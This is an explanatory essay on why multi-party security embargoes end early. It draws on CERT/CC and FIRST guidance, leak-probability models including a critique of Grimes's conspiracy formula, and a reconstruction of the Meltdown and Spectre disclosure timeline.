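# Why large security embargoes end early, and what that means for flaws found by AI in the thousands

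## What a security embargo is and how it can end early

A security embargo is an agreement among those who know of an unpublished flaw in software or hardware to keep it secret until a set date. It gives vendors of the affected products time to prepare fixes before attackers learn of the flaw. Embargoes are part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and the two sides agree on when to tell the public. When several vendors must fix the same flaw, the process is called multi-party disclosure, and the number of people who know can grow from a handful of engineers to hundreds. Some embargoes last a few days, while the one on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws lasted about seven months.

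These customs developed for flaws that people found one at a time. AI systems now find thousands of them, so it is worth asking how often embargoes fail and why.

Much of the written guidance comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the process and how it can go wrong, and CERT/CC maintains an online edition. FIRST, an international forum of security and incident response teams, wrote the other main text, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), because earlier standards dealt mostly with one researcher reporting to one company.

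### From finder to user

Suppose a researcher, Ines, discovers that a malformed image can take over any program that uses a certain free image-decoding library. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* would call Ines the finder, and also the reporter once she writes to the three volunteers who maintain the library. The volunteers are a vendor, which in this field means anyone who creates or maintains the vulnerable product, paid or not. They are also upstream, because they write the code and its fix. Two Linux distributions, a phone maker and a printer company are downstream, because they ship the library inside their own products. The deployers run those products and have to install the fix.

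The volunteers may need only an afternoon to write the fix, but it protects almost nobody until each downstream vendor has merged it, tested it and sent it out. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes a real example from Android phones a decade ago. The library's developer fixed the code, Google added the fix to Android, the manufacturer updated its own build, and the network carrier customised and tested that build before the phone's owner received it. Each extra step lowers the chance that the fix arrives in good time, or at all.

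CERT/CC calls that a vertical supply chain. In a horizontal one, many vendors have made the same mistake in separate code, often because they followed the same faulty or vague specification, and each has to write its own fix. Such cases are rarer and much harder to manage. CERT/CC still counts the 2002 flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex it has coordinated. In another case, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps that left their encrypted connections open to interception, and dealt with thousands of vendors.

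Ines can't know everyone who ships the library, and the volunteers may not either. This is the usual reason to bring in a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, which passes reports between finders and vendors and negotiates dates. A coordinator also reduces the number of separate conversations. CERT/CC points out that if N participants all write to one another, they form N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five participants and 4,950 for a hundred. If each participant writes only to the coordinator, there is just one conversation per participant.

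CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as a social agreement among peers, with no contract and no legal penalty for breaking it. Anyone may refuse the terms or leave. Participants occasionally sign a non-disclosure agreement, but most multi-party cases move too fast and involve too many organisations for lawyers to draw one up each time. The embargo must specify the exact date and time it ends, here called the planned date, and should last from a few days to a few months. Participants may revise the date, but CERT/CC rules out repeatedly extending the embargo to postpone publication indefinitely. Under CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, a vendor who joins late should accept the existing terms before seeing the report.

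CNCF TAG Security's *Embargo Policy* for open-source cloud projects forbids members to publish, share or even hint at embargoed information. Anyone who accidentally discloses any of it must tell the project's security contacts what they disclosed and to whom.

### Why vendors publish on the same day

Suppose the phone maker has its update ready on Monday and the printer company needs three more weeks. Releasing the update on Monday would protect the phone maker's customers but put the printer company's customers in more danger, because anyone could compare the old and new phone software to see what changed, and the printers would still have the same flaw. FIRST warns vendors of this effect.

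CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* describes two competing concerns without choosing between them. Waiting for a slow vendor seems unfair to the customers of vendors that already have a fix, but publishing before the slow vendor is ready seems just as unfair to its customers, who are put at risk. The prospect of future cases discourages quick vendors from publishing early. A company that does so repeatedly will probably get no advance notice of the next flaw, when it may be the one that needs more time.

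In 2015, a working group under NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, recorded in *Multi-party disclosure WG* that fast vendors feel pressure to wait for the slowest because they fear being excluded if they protect their own users promptly. The group named one vendor that would not wait for embargoes at all, the operating system project OpenBSD. One option is to notify such a vendor later. If a vendor's policy allows seven days of secrecy and the embargo has three weeks left, CERT/CC suggests notifying that vendor in two weeks.

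An embargo can also end before every vendor is ready. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* allows the parties to publish once a quorum of vendors has fixes, after weighing those vendors' market share, how fixes reach users, and the possible harm to infrastructure or public safety. CERT/CC admits that it has no formula for balancing these factors.

### Three routes to an early end

An embargo ends early when the flaw becomes public before the planned date, whatever the cause. This includes cases where a quorum decides to go ahead early. The early ends that cause trouble are the ones the participants did not choose, and these happen in three ways.

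A **participant leak** happens when someone inside the embargo lets the secret out, by mistake or deliberately. For example, an engineer at the printer company might forward the report to a contractor, who pastes it into a public bug tracker. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* gives similar examples, such as a stray address on an email or too much talk at a conference. A leak can do damage even without the details. CERT/CC reports in *Disclosure Timing* that, in its experience, a skilled person who knows only that a particular feature contains a flaw can find it.

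The risk of a leak grows with the number of people told, even if each of them is very unlikely to leak. That number is higher than the number of companies told, since several people at each vendor usually work on a case. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* adds that a wider audience brings in people with no practice in handling embargoed information. For the flaws in Log4j, a widely used logging library, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and was fairly sure that it had missed some. This count indicates how many vendors flaws in a single library can involve, but it doesn't show whether that many could keep a secret.

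**Inference from a fix.** The volunteers add their repair to the library's public code a week before the planned date, with the bland description "tidy up length handling". A stranger who reads every change to that library notices a new line that rejects pictures of negative width. Without being told anything by insiders, the stranger works out what such pictures used to do and posts the answer.

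An embargo can end early when outsiders work out the flaw from its fix. The risk grows with the number of fixes they can see, including public code changes and updates that one vendor ships before the rest. Projects that do all their work in the open are the most exposed. CERT/CC's account of why embargoes end early names the wide spread of discovery skills, leaks among participants, and adversaries who follow no rules, but does not list this route separately. It should be considered separately because even a small, discreet group can reveal a flaw by fixing it.

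An embargo can end early through **independent discovery**. A student on another continent runs a home-made testing tool against the same library, hits the same crash and writes a blog post about it, without having learned anything from Ines or anyone Ines told. The chance of this depends on how many capable searchers, human or automated, are looking at the same code. The participants can't control that number, however discreet they are.

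A second finder may report the flaw privately, in which case the embargo can continue. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* advises the vendor to check whether the new report really is independent and to consider an earlier disclosure date, since a flaw that two people have found may be easy to find. Independence is hard to check, and a vendor may mistake a leak for a coincidence or the reverse, because researchers talk to one another and hunt in the same places. A casual remark about having found something interesting in a product can send others to look. Bug bounties, which pay for reports, sometimes give a finder a reason to share a discovery with friends so that several of them can claim the money.

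The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is to end early by any of the three routes. This is true even if the hazard rate, the chance per day that an embargo still in force ends early, stays constant. Exposure can be measured in embargo-days. One embargo-day is one flaw report held under embargo for one day, so ten reports held for thirty days make 300 embargo-days. CERT/CC considers a short embargo a more reliable protection against leaks than a small group, because the group often has to be large to include every affected vendor.

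This advice is awkward to follow in large cases. CERT/CC notes that cases with more parties and products tend to take longer to resolve, even when the flaw itself is simple. Yet its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends considering a shorter embargo for larger cases, because the chance of failure grows quickly with each added party. Together, these points imply that in the biggest cases some vendors will not be ready by the disclosure date, even if everyone behaves well.

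### What secrecy costs

While the embargo holds, the owner of a vulnerable printer doesn't know about the flaw, and so has no reason to disconnect the printer from the internet or block incoming pictures, though either might be enough to protect it. The embargo still benefits the owner if attackers don't know about the flaw either, but attackers never agreed to it. CERT/CC calls every embargo contingent because anyone who looks may find the flaw, and the people who find it may not care about the vendors' schedule.

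The NTIA working group distinguished between embargoes that are intact, those that have leaked publicly, and those that have leaked silently. In a silent leak, attackers know about the flaw while the participants believe the embargo is still in force. The group thought this was worse than a public leak, which at least allows users to act, and suspected that intact embargoes were rarer than people supposed. These were the impressions of experienced practitioners, who had no measurements to support them. Any count of early ends excludes silent leaks by definition, so an embargo that reaches its planned date can be recorded as a success even if it leaked months earlier.

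Attackers are sometimes already exploiting a flaw when it is published. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, examined 495 flaws that the firm had newly recorded as exploited in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 23.43% of them on or before the day the flaw's entry appeared in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities; for 2025 the share was 28.93%. These figures do not measure how often embargoes fail, because they cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small part of all flaws, and many of those may never have been under embargo. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that nobody else knows about an unpublished flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US agency CISA and four partner agencies, similarly cautions that long embargoes do not necessarily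 reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the flaw themselves.

The NTIA group also questioned how much hiding any particular flaw achieves if flaws are plentiful, since an attacker who misses one will find another just as useful.

A project can reduce the harm by announcing shortly beforehand that fixes are coming. On 28 April 2016 the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, announced that it would release fixes for several serious defects on 3 May, giving users and downstream vendors five days to prepare. FIRST presents such notices as a compromise, common where many vendors are involved and confidentiality is hard to keep. CERT/CC warns against releasing partial information ("Don't tease"), since rumours attract skilled searchers. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a notice with only a date and the name of a large product helps a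 searcher very little, while one that names the faulty feature may reveal nearly everything they need.

### When an embargo fails

*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) presents Vultron, CERT/CC's protocol for multi-party disclosure. Its rules for ending an embargo vary in how binding they are. An embargo *shall* end immediately when information about the flaw, or code that exploits it, becomes public. It *should* end early if there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw or have working exploit code, and it *may* end early if there is evidence that they know the technical details. CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* also rules out new embargoes on flaws that are already public or under attack.

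After a leak, CERT/CC wants participants to establish what leaked and how, then decide how to respond. If only some details leaked, they should at least consider disclosing earlier. If the flaw itself is public, they should publish whatever advice they have while the vendor speeds up the fix. Even confirming that the vendor is working on the problem helps deployers decide what to do. If attacks have begun, CERT/CC's *Active Exploitation* favours disclosing what is known as soon as possible, preferably with some means of protection, even if no patch exists. Planning beforehand makes all of this much easier, and CERT/CC says every participant should have a plan.

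FIRST's advice depends on who disclosed the flaw early. If the finder did, the vendor should get in touch, express disappointment but stay positive, and try to contain any further leaks. FIRST lists many reasons a finder might publish early, including that the vendor never replied. A vendor that leaks should trace the cause, tighten its controls and make a public statement. If the coordinator was responsible, the vendors can prioritize the fix and issue an interim advisory.

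CERT/CC advises against punishing suspected leakers, while FIRST suggests that communities sharing embargoed information could penalise breaches of trust, up to expulsion. The gap is narrower in practice, because CERT/CC leaves participants free to choose their partners and shun anyone with a history of broken embargoes. There are good reasons not to punish suspected leaks. Many leaks are accidents, and some suspected leaks are independent discoveries. A member who expects expulsion also has a reason to keep quiet about a misdirected email, which leaves the other participants relying on an embargo that may already have failed.

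## Probability models of secrecy among many parties

CERT/CC illustrates the risk of a large embargo with a calculation. If each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking during a case, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with 10 parties, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

To get these figures, let *p* be the chance that any one party leaks. That party keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If the parties act independently of one another, the chance that all *n* of them keep it is 1 − p multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one leak:

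1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n = 100 parties independently has a probability p = 0.001 of leaking, the chance that everyone stays silent is 0.999^100, or 0.905, so the chance of a leak is 9.5%.

Each added party raises the chance of a leak by less than the one before, so CERT/CC is wrong to say that the chance "increases exponentially" with the number of parties, though the numbers are right. An extra party makes a difference only if nobody else has leaked, so adding one to *n* others raises the chance by p(1 − p)^n. The first party adds 0.1 percentage points and the 1,001st adds 0.037. While *np* is well below 1, the risk is almost proportional to the number of parties, and ten parties carry about ten times the risk of one. Growth then slows, with the risk rising from 63% at 1,000 parties to 86% at 2,000 and 95% at 3,000. The chance that nobody leaks does change exponentially, because it shrinks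 by the same factor with each new party.

A coordinator therefore gains less per vendor by leaving vendors out of a large embargo. In a small embargo, each vendor left out reduces the risk by about the same amount, but in an embargo of 1,000, leaving out 50 lowers the risk only from 63% to 61%.

### The 1,643 vendors told about Log4j

CERT/CC cites its notification of 1,643 vendors about Log4j as evidence that 1,000 parties is a realistic number. The formula gives an 81% chance of a leak for a group of 1,643. But the flaw was already public by the time CERT/CC notified those vendors.

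An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the software (US Cyber Safety Review Board, *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, 2022). Someone else disclosed the flaw before Apache had released an upgrade to the public. On 9 December, details appeared on Twitter and code demonstrating an attack on GitHub (CERT-EU, *Java Logging Package RCE Vulnerability*, 2021). Apache announced the flaw on a public mailing list the next day (Goers, *CVE-2021-44228*, 2021).

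CERT/CC sent its notice to vendors, *VU#930724* (2021), late on 13 December. The notice's stated purpose was to "collect and track vulnerability status", and it asked vendors for public references. CERT/CC's vulnerability note, *Apache Log4j allows insecure JNDI lookups*, published two days later, gives an earlier public date, 29 November. The note links to code changes in Apache's public repository, which may explain that date.

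CERT/CC never asked the 1,643 vendors to keep the flaw secret, so their number shows how many parties may need to hear about one flaw, but not how large an embargo can be. The private phase of the case, which did not include them, lasted at most fifteen days and ended early.

### Adding time

CERT/CC's *p* covers a whole case, whatever its length, although a vendor that holds a secret for six months has more chances to leak it than one that holds it for a week. It also omits outsiders, who can end an embargo without any leak. A fuller model needs three daily rates: the rate *a* at which any one party leaks, the rate *f* at which outsiders infer the flaw from a fix, and the rate *r* of independent discovery.

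With *n* parties, leaks occur at a rate of *an*. If an event has a small, constant chance *h* of happening each day, the chance of getting through *t* days without it is (1 − h)^t, which is very close to e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The embargo survives only if none of the three events happens. Multiplying the three survival chances adds up the rates in the exponent, so the chance of an early end by day *t* is

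1 − e^(−(an + f + r)t)

The sum an + f + r is the hazard rate. If a case lasts 90 days, CERT/CC's figure of 1 in 1,000 per case corresponds to a leak rate of about 1 in 90,000 per party per day.

The table below uses that leak rate to compare two ways of making a 100-party, 90-day embargo safer. The rates for outsiders are invented for illustration.

| Combined rate for outsiders (f + r) | 100 parties, 90 days | 50 parties, 90 days | 100 parties, 45 days |
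|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 a day | 10.3% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.01 a day | 63.2% | 61.3% | 39.3% |

In the first row, nearly all the risk comes from leaks by parties to the embargo, and halving the parties works almost as well as halving the time. In the second row, nearly all of it comes from outsiders, and their part of the risk doesn't depend on how many vendors know. Halving the parties therefore achieves almost nothing, and the embargo would have a 59% chance of ending early even without leaks, so only shortening it helps. In general, halving the time halves the whole exponent, while halving the parties halves only the part due to leaks. CERT/CC prefers shortening an embargo to limiting the number of parties mainly because the group often can't be small, and the formula gives a second reason.

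The rates are less separate than the formula implies. When a vendor ships its update early or edits its code in public, outsiders can find the flaw by reading the changes, so excluding that vendor lowers *f* as well as *an*. Cases with more parties also tend to take longer. If doubling the number of parties also doubles the time they need, the leak term *ant* quadruples. The risk then grows faster than linearly at first, but not exponentially.

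At a meeting in April 2026, CPANSec (2026), which handles flaws in CPAN, the public archive of Perl software, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14 because outsiders might find the same flaws. It said that language models are speeding up discovery, and that many security specialists regard any flaw an AI system could find as effectively public already. Some CPAN authors objected. When an embargo involves only CPANSec and one author, there is hardly anyone to remove, so the only way left to reduce the risk is to shorten the embargo. Under the formula, if the rate of independent discovery has doubled, halving the embargo only restores the old level of risk, and if it has risen tenfold, a 14-day embargo is riskier than a 28-day one used to be.

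### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

These formulas are of little use without a realistic leak rate. Grimes (2016) tried to estimate one from history in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. To test claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings, he asked how long so many people could have kept the secret.

Grimes assumed that conspirators generally try to keep their secret and that a single leak exposes it. He left out discovery by outsiders, which amounts to setting *f* and *r* to zero. If each of N people has a probability *p* of a fatal leak each year, his chance of exposure within *t* years is

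L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The expression for φ is CERT/CC's formula again, with people instead of parties and a year instead of a case.

To estimate *p*, he took three secrets that had been exposed and assumed that each had had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The first was PRISM, the surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe them. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. With L set to one half, the formula gives a minimum value of *p* for each.

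| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure, to favor the conspirators. Even so, he found that with about 2,500 people, the risk of exposure passed 5% within five years. A faked Moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure in under four years.

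Embargoes are much shorter than the conspiracies Grimes studied. At his lowest leak rate, a secret kept by 1,000 people for 90 days would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure, and at his highest about 5%. CERT/CC's example gives 63% for 1,000 parties. Some of the gap arises because a party is an organisation and may include many people. Most of the rest arises because little is known about the leak rate.

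### The correction, and a second problem

Grimes also modelled conspiracies whose members gradually die, but he put their falling numbers into a formula that works only for a constant rate. Three days after publication, a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that the resulting curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced *tφ* with the integral of the yearly rate over the whole period. His main conclusions, which assumed a constant number of conspirators, did not change.

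The corrected version is needed for embargoes because the number of parties who know also changes, usually upwards. Suppose that 10 parties know about a flaw for 60 days while they write the fix, and then 990 more join them for a final 10 days. Adding up the number of parties who know on each day gives 10,600, against 70,000 if all 1,000 had known from the start. At CERT/CC's illustrative leak rate, the chance of a leak is 11% with the staged approach and 54% without it. This is a strong argument for telling those who write the fix first and downstream vendors later, a practice CERT/CC already describes. Staging does not reduce the chance that outsiders discover the flaw, because they have all 70 days either way.

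The correction leaves another problem in place. Grimes uses φ, the probability of at least one leak in a year, as if it were a yearly rate. A probability can't exceed 1, so in his model even a conspiracy of the whole world would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The answer also depends on the choice of time unit. Grimes's follow-up paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), converts the same *p* to a weekly figure and finds that 886,640 drug-company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. The yearly version of the formula gives about 160 weeks for the same people. Using N times *p* as the rate removes the discrepancy. The error is small when N times *p* is small, as it would be for any plausible embargo at Grimes's lowest rate.

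### Objections to the estimate

Critics objected more to the data than to the algebra. In the discussion below the paper, a reader complained that Grimes had only three examples. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none, and Richard Tol answered that there were still too few observations to conclude anything. Bauch's point is fair but limited, because the highest of the three estimates is 60 times the lowest.

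All three secrets also came out. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, both object that the sample omits secrets still being kept, which would make people look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but replied that he had deliberately overcounted the people involved, which lowers *p*. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins suggests the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 people instead of 30,000, the estimate of *p* rises a hundredfold. There is no way to tell which of the two errors is larger.

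The dates are uncertain too. Grimes dates the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment and, in his view, the study became unethical. Hagen objects that officials had been deceiving the men since 1932, and that what matters is how long people kept the secret, shameful or not. Counting 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen overstates the case, though, in treating the 40 years as proof that the analysis is invalid, because under Grimes's own formula and lowest rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting that long.

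Hagen's other main objection is that leaks often fail to expose anything. In 2006, a technician at the phone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but the allegation had little effect. Snowden, seven years later, had documents to prove his claims. The objection has less force for software flaws, because a skilled reader who learns where the flaw is can test the claim on a copy of the program. A single leak can therefore probably break an embargo more easily than it can expose a political conspiracy.

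An NSA employee who talks risks prison, while an engineer who breaks an embargo usually risks exclusion from the next one. But the engineer has to stay silent only until a known date, and for a purpose most engineers support. It isn't obvious which is more likely to leak, so Grimes's figures can't be used as the leak rate among vendors.

### Unequal and connected parties

A single value of *p* hides differences between parties, and which parties are in an embargo can affect the risk far more than how many there are. Suppose that 99 vendors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking and one has a 1 in 10 chance. The overall risk is 10.9%, close to what CERT/CC's formula gives for 100 vendors that each have the average chance. Leaving out the riskiest vendor reduces it to 1%, while leaving out any of the others changes it by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

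Some parties are risky because their security is poor, and others because of the law. CERT/CC points out that some governments require companies to hand over reports of flaws, and that the agencies receiving them may not consider themselves bound by the embargo. The news site CyberScoop reported that Chinese rules give companies two days to do this. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried that such rules could give China's government early access to serious flaws, though it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the Log4j flaw before it became public. CERT/CC advises treating a party known to leak like one that accepts only very short embargoes, by telling it late or letting it learn from the public announcement.

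The formula also assumes that the parties leak independently, and they may not. If 1,000 parties all read the report on one shared bug tracker, and the only danger is that someone misconfigures it, each party still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking. But they would all leak together, so the chance of an early end is 0.1%. At the other extreme, if no two parties ever leaked in the same case, their chances would add up to 100%. CERT/CC's 63% lies between the two. Even an exact value of *p* is not enough to calculate the risk without some knowledge of how the parties are connected.

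Connections between parties can also raise *p* itself, since a rumour from one vendor may prompt an engineer at another to confirm it. Widening the group also brings in less experienced organisations, so the average party may be less reliable in a large embargo than in a small one.

The risk of a leak also depends on whether the 1 in 1,000 chance applies to each vendor or each person. With 50 vendors, the risk is 5% if it applies to vendors. If it applies to people and each vendor assigns 20 of them to the case, there are 1,000 potential leakers and the risk is 63%.

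CERT/CC offers the 1 in 1,000 only as an example and says the real probability is hard to measure. With 100 parties, a *p* of 1 in 10,000 gives a 1% risk and a *p* of 1 in 100 gives 63%, so the formula can support almost any policy. Narrowing the range would take a lot of data. If a coordinator observed 1,000 parties across many cases and none of them leaked, *p* could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance that no party would leak. Linux distributions share a mailing list whose published records let outsiders count the embargoes that ended early, but nobody has measured *p* directly for the vendors in a large case.

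### Vultron's rules on size and length

The rules in CERT/CC's Vultron protocol don't depend on knowing *p*. Householder names scale and duration as the two factors that contribute most to an embargo's success or failure, other things being equal. Under the protocol, participants should keep the group as small and the embargo as short as they can while still dealing adequately with the flaw. But the protocol also calls for including every known vendor of affected software, so for a library as common as Log4j, the smallest adequate group might still exceed 1,000.

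Householder's rule for embargo length is that the shortest proposal wins. If a finder offers 30 days and the vendor wants 90, they should agree on 30 immediately and treat the other 60 as a proposed extension.

He gives two arguments for this. The first is that the finder has the information and doesn't have to share it, so a vendor that rejects 30 days may end up with none. If any embargo is better than no embargo while there is no fix, the vendor should accept 30 days and then ask for more. The second treats an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. Both sides are willing to stay silent on each of the first 30 days and disagree only from day 31, so the longest embargo acceptable to both is the shorter of the two proposals.

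If attackers already know about a flaw, an embargo mainly keeps users from protecting themselves, and even a short one may be worse than none. The Vultron protocol rules out new embargoes when there is evidence of attacks, but a leak may leave no evidence.

When there are several proposals, participants sort them by end date and accept the earliest. They then consider each later date in turn until they reject one. If vendors propose 30, 60 and 90 days, and the group accepts 60 but not 90, the embargo lasts 60 days. When two cases merge because both flaws turn out to come from the same library, the earlier of the agreed dates applies unless the parties negotiate a new one.

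With a constant hazard rate of 1% a day, an embargo has a 26% chance of ending early in its first 30 days and, if it lasts that long, the same chance in the next 30. Three 30-day embargoes in a row therefore carry the same total risk as one of 90 days. The advantage of starting short and extending is that the parties get two chances to stop, when they know more about how the fixes are going and whether anyone else has found the flaw.

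The rule also tends to shorten the starting embargo as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party that wants a very short one. A shorter embargo helps with the higher risk of leaks in a large group, but it works against slow vendors, which large groups also tend to have more of. In the earlier image library example, the printer company needed three weeks more than the phone maker. Under Vultron, it would get them only if the others agreed to an extension or if a case lead appointed to settle the dispute decided in its favour.

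## Meltdown and Spectre: a seven-month embargo reconstructed

The embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre had a 90-day deadline, later extended to 222 days, but it ended on day 216. Dozens of organisations took part. The embargo's last weeks can be followed almost day by day because the US Congress later asked the main organisations to explain their actions.

The flaws come from speculative execution, a shortcut used by modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. It discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory, and an attacker's program can use them to work out what the processor read. A malicious program, or in some cases a web page, could steal passwords and encryption keys that belonged to other programs. On a cloud server, one customer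 could spy on another.

No single company could fix this. Chip makers had to change the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and operating system makers had to isolate their systems' memory more strictly. Cloud providers had to install both changes across their servers, and computer makers had to pass the new microcode on to owners. Art Manion of CERT/CC told the Senate that, even then, most of the flaws would need newly designed processors to fix completely (Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*).

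### Who knew, and when

Jann Horn worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. On 1 June 2017 he emailed Intel, AMD and Arm. According to The Verge's *How an industry-breaking bug stayed secret for seven months* (2018), he left the three chip makers to work out who else was affected, and asked them not to share information unnecessarily.

The later dates come mostly from the companies. Intel (2018) gave its account in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, gave hers to the Senate in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018). The news site SearchSecurity reported on a conference panel in *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) and on a confidential Intel document in *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures* (2018).

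| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Project Zero tells Intel, AMD and Arm | The Verge |
| By 11 June | Arm tells the partners that design their own processors on its architecture | Kim |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team learns of the flaws | SearchSecurity |
| 7 August | Project Zero grants an extension of its 90-day deadline | SearchSecurity |
| Late October | Microsoft tells the others that it has an attack that works through browsers | SearchSecurity |
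| Early November | Chip makers, researchers and a few vendors meet in person | SearchSecurity |
| End of November | Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, receives official notice | SearchSecurity |
| 29 November | Intel tells computer makers about one of the Spectre flaws | SearchSecurity |
| January 2018 | Arm tells the partners that use its finished designs | Kim |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned date | Intel |

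Without an extension, Project Zero would have published on 30 August. AMD told Congress that Google moved the date twice, first to 3 January and then to 9 January, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. The flaws became public on 3 January. If the parties had kept to the first extension, the embargo would have ended on its planned date, although news of the flaws would still have been spreading the day before.

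The chip makers controlled who was told about the flaws. At the start, they assumed that Horn had told other parts of Google, although he had written in his email that he had not, and Google's own response team lost 45 days as a result. Until the November meeting, vendors mostly dealt with the chip makers separately. "We were all afraid to talk to one another," Matt Linton of Google's response team recalled on the panel. This caution probably lengthened the embargo, because vendors take longer to write fixes when they cannot share information.

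Only rough figures exist for the size of the group. SearchSecurity put it at dozens of organisations, and Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, spoke of thousands of people. The House wrote to seven companies and the Senate to 12 organisations, but these were only the ones Congress wanted to question. Many of the thousands of people probably joined late, since the computer makers had known for just 35 days when the flaws became public.

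### Whom the companies left out

Intel did not tell US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, about the flaws before publication. At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing in July 2018, its chairman, John Thune, said that IBM was the only company to report contacting the US government beforehand, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help with coordination (MeriTalk, 2018). Some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, got advance notice. In letters that February, the committee had asked whether a foreign government could have exploited the flaws before they became public (Senate Commerce Committee, 2018).

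Intel defended its choice by saying that nobody had seen an attack and that industrial control systems seemed to face little risk, because most of them do not run untrusted programs. It argued that telling more companies would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any sooner. It had intended to brief governments shortly before 9 January. Google held that the vendors should decide whom to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

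Manion told the senators that the delay in informing the government was "probably too long", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Defense One (2018) quotes him as saying that CERT/CC would also have suggested telling more hardware vendors. But he acknowledged that telling governments is difficult for vendors that sell worldwide, because if they tell one, they have to decide which others to tell. A few days' notice isn't reliable either. A Microsoft programme alerts approved governments five days before planned publication. In this case that would have been 4 January, the day after the flaws became public.

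Some companies were left out too. Red Hat's Christopher Robinson said he had to be "very vocal" to bring in other commercial Linux companies, whose engineers then helped write the fixes. Marty Puranik, who ran the cloud host Atlantic.net, said his staff learned that something was coming when they noticed unusual patches to Linux (Dubois (2018), in *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement*). He believed most companies outside the leading group did not hear until just after Christmas.

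### From a public patch to a working attack

Public clues began to appear in November, by Manion's account. The most revealing were in Linux, which runs most cloud servers and whose developers discuss and store their code in public. They were working on page table isolation, which separates the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, from the memory that ordinary programs can see. The work had an innocent explanation, because page table isolation also helps against lesser attacks that reveal where the kernel sits in memory.

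The hurry was harder to explain. The Verge recounts that Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, merged a related patch on 18 December, one day after a new kernel release, when such work would normally wait for the next release. Emails from a month earlier suggested that the developers also meant to add the change to old versions of the kernel. On 20 December the Linux writer Jonathan Corbet concluded that it had "all the markings of a security patch" with a deadline. Observers could now guess that programs were able to get information from the kernel, but they did not know how.

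The new code treated all processors of the type that Intel and AMD make as vulnerable, and it slowed them down. On 26 December Tom Lendacky, an AMD engineer, wrote to the public Linux mailing list that AMD's chips did not need it because they did not allow memory references, "including speculative references", to reach privileged data in the way that the code was meant to prevent. Chris Williams of The Register, a technology news site, said that nobody had mentioned speculation in public until then, and that this mention "was the trigger".

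Relevant research was already public. In June a team at Graz University of Technology had published a paper on defending the kernel, and in July Anders Fogh had described an unsuccessful attempt at a similar attack. Rumours spread on Twitter and mailing lists, along with the result of a test in which the patch made a database 17% slower. On 2 January The Register published Williams's article on an "Intel processor design flaw", which combined the Linux emails, Lendacky's message and the earlier research. Williams argued that anyone skilled enough to exploit the flaw could have worked it out without his article.

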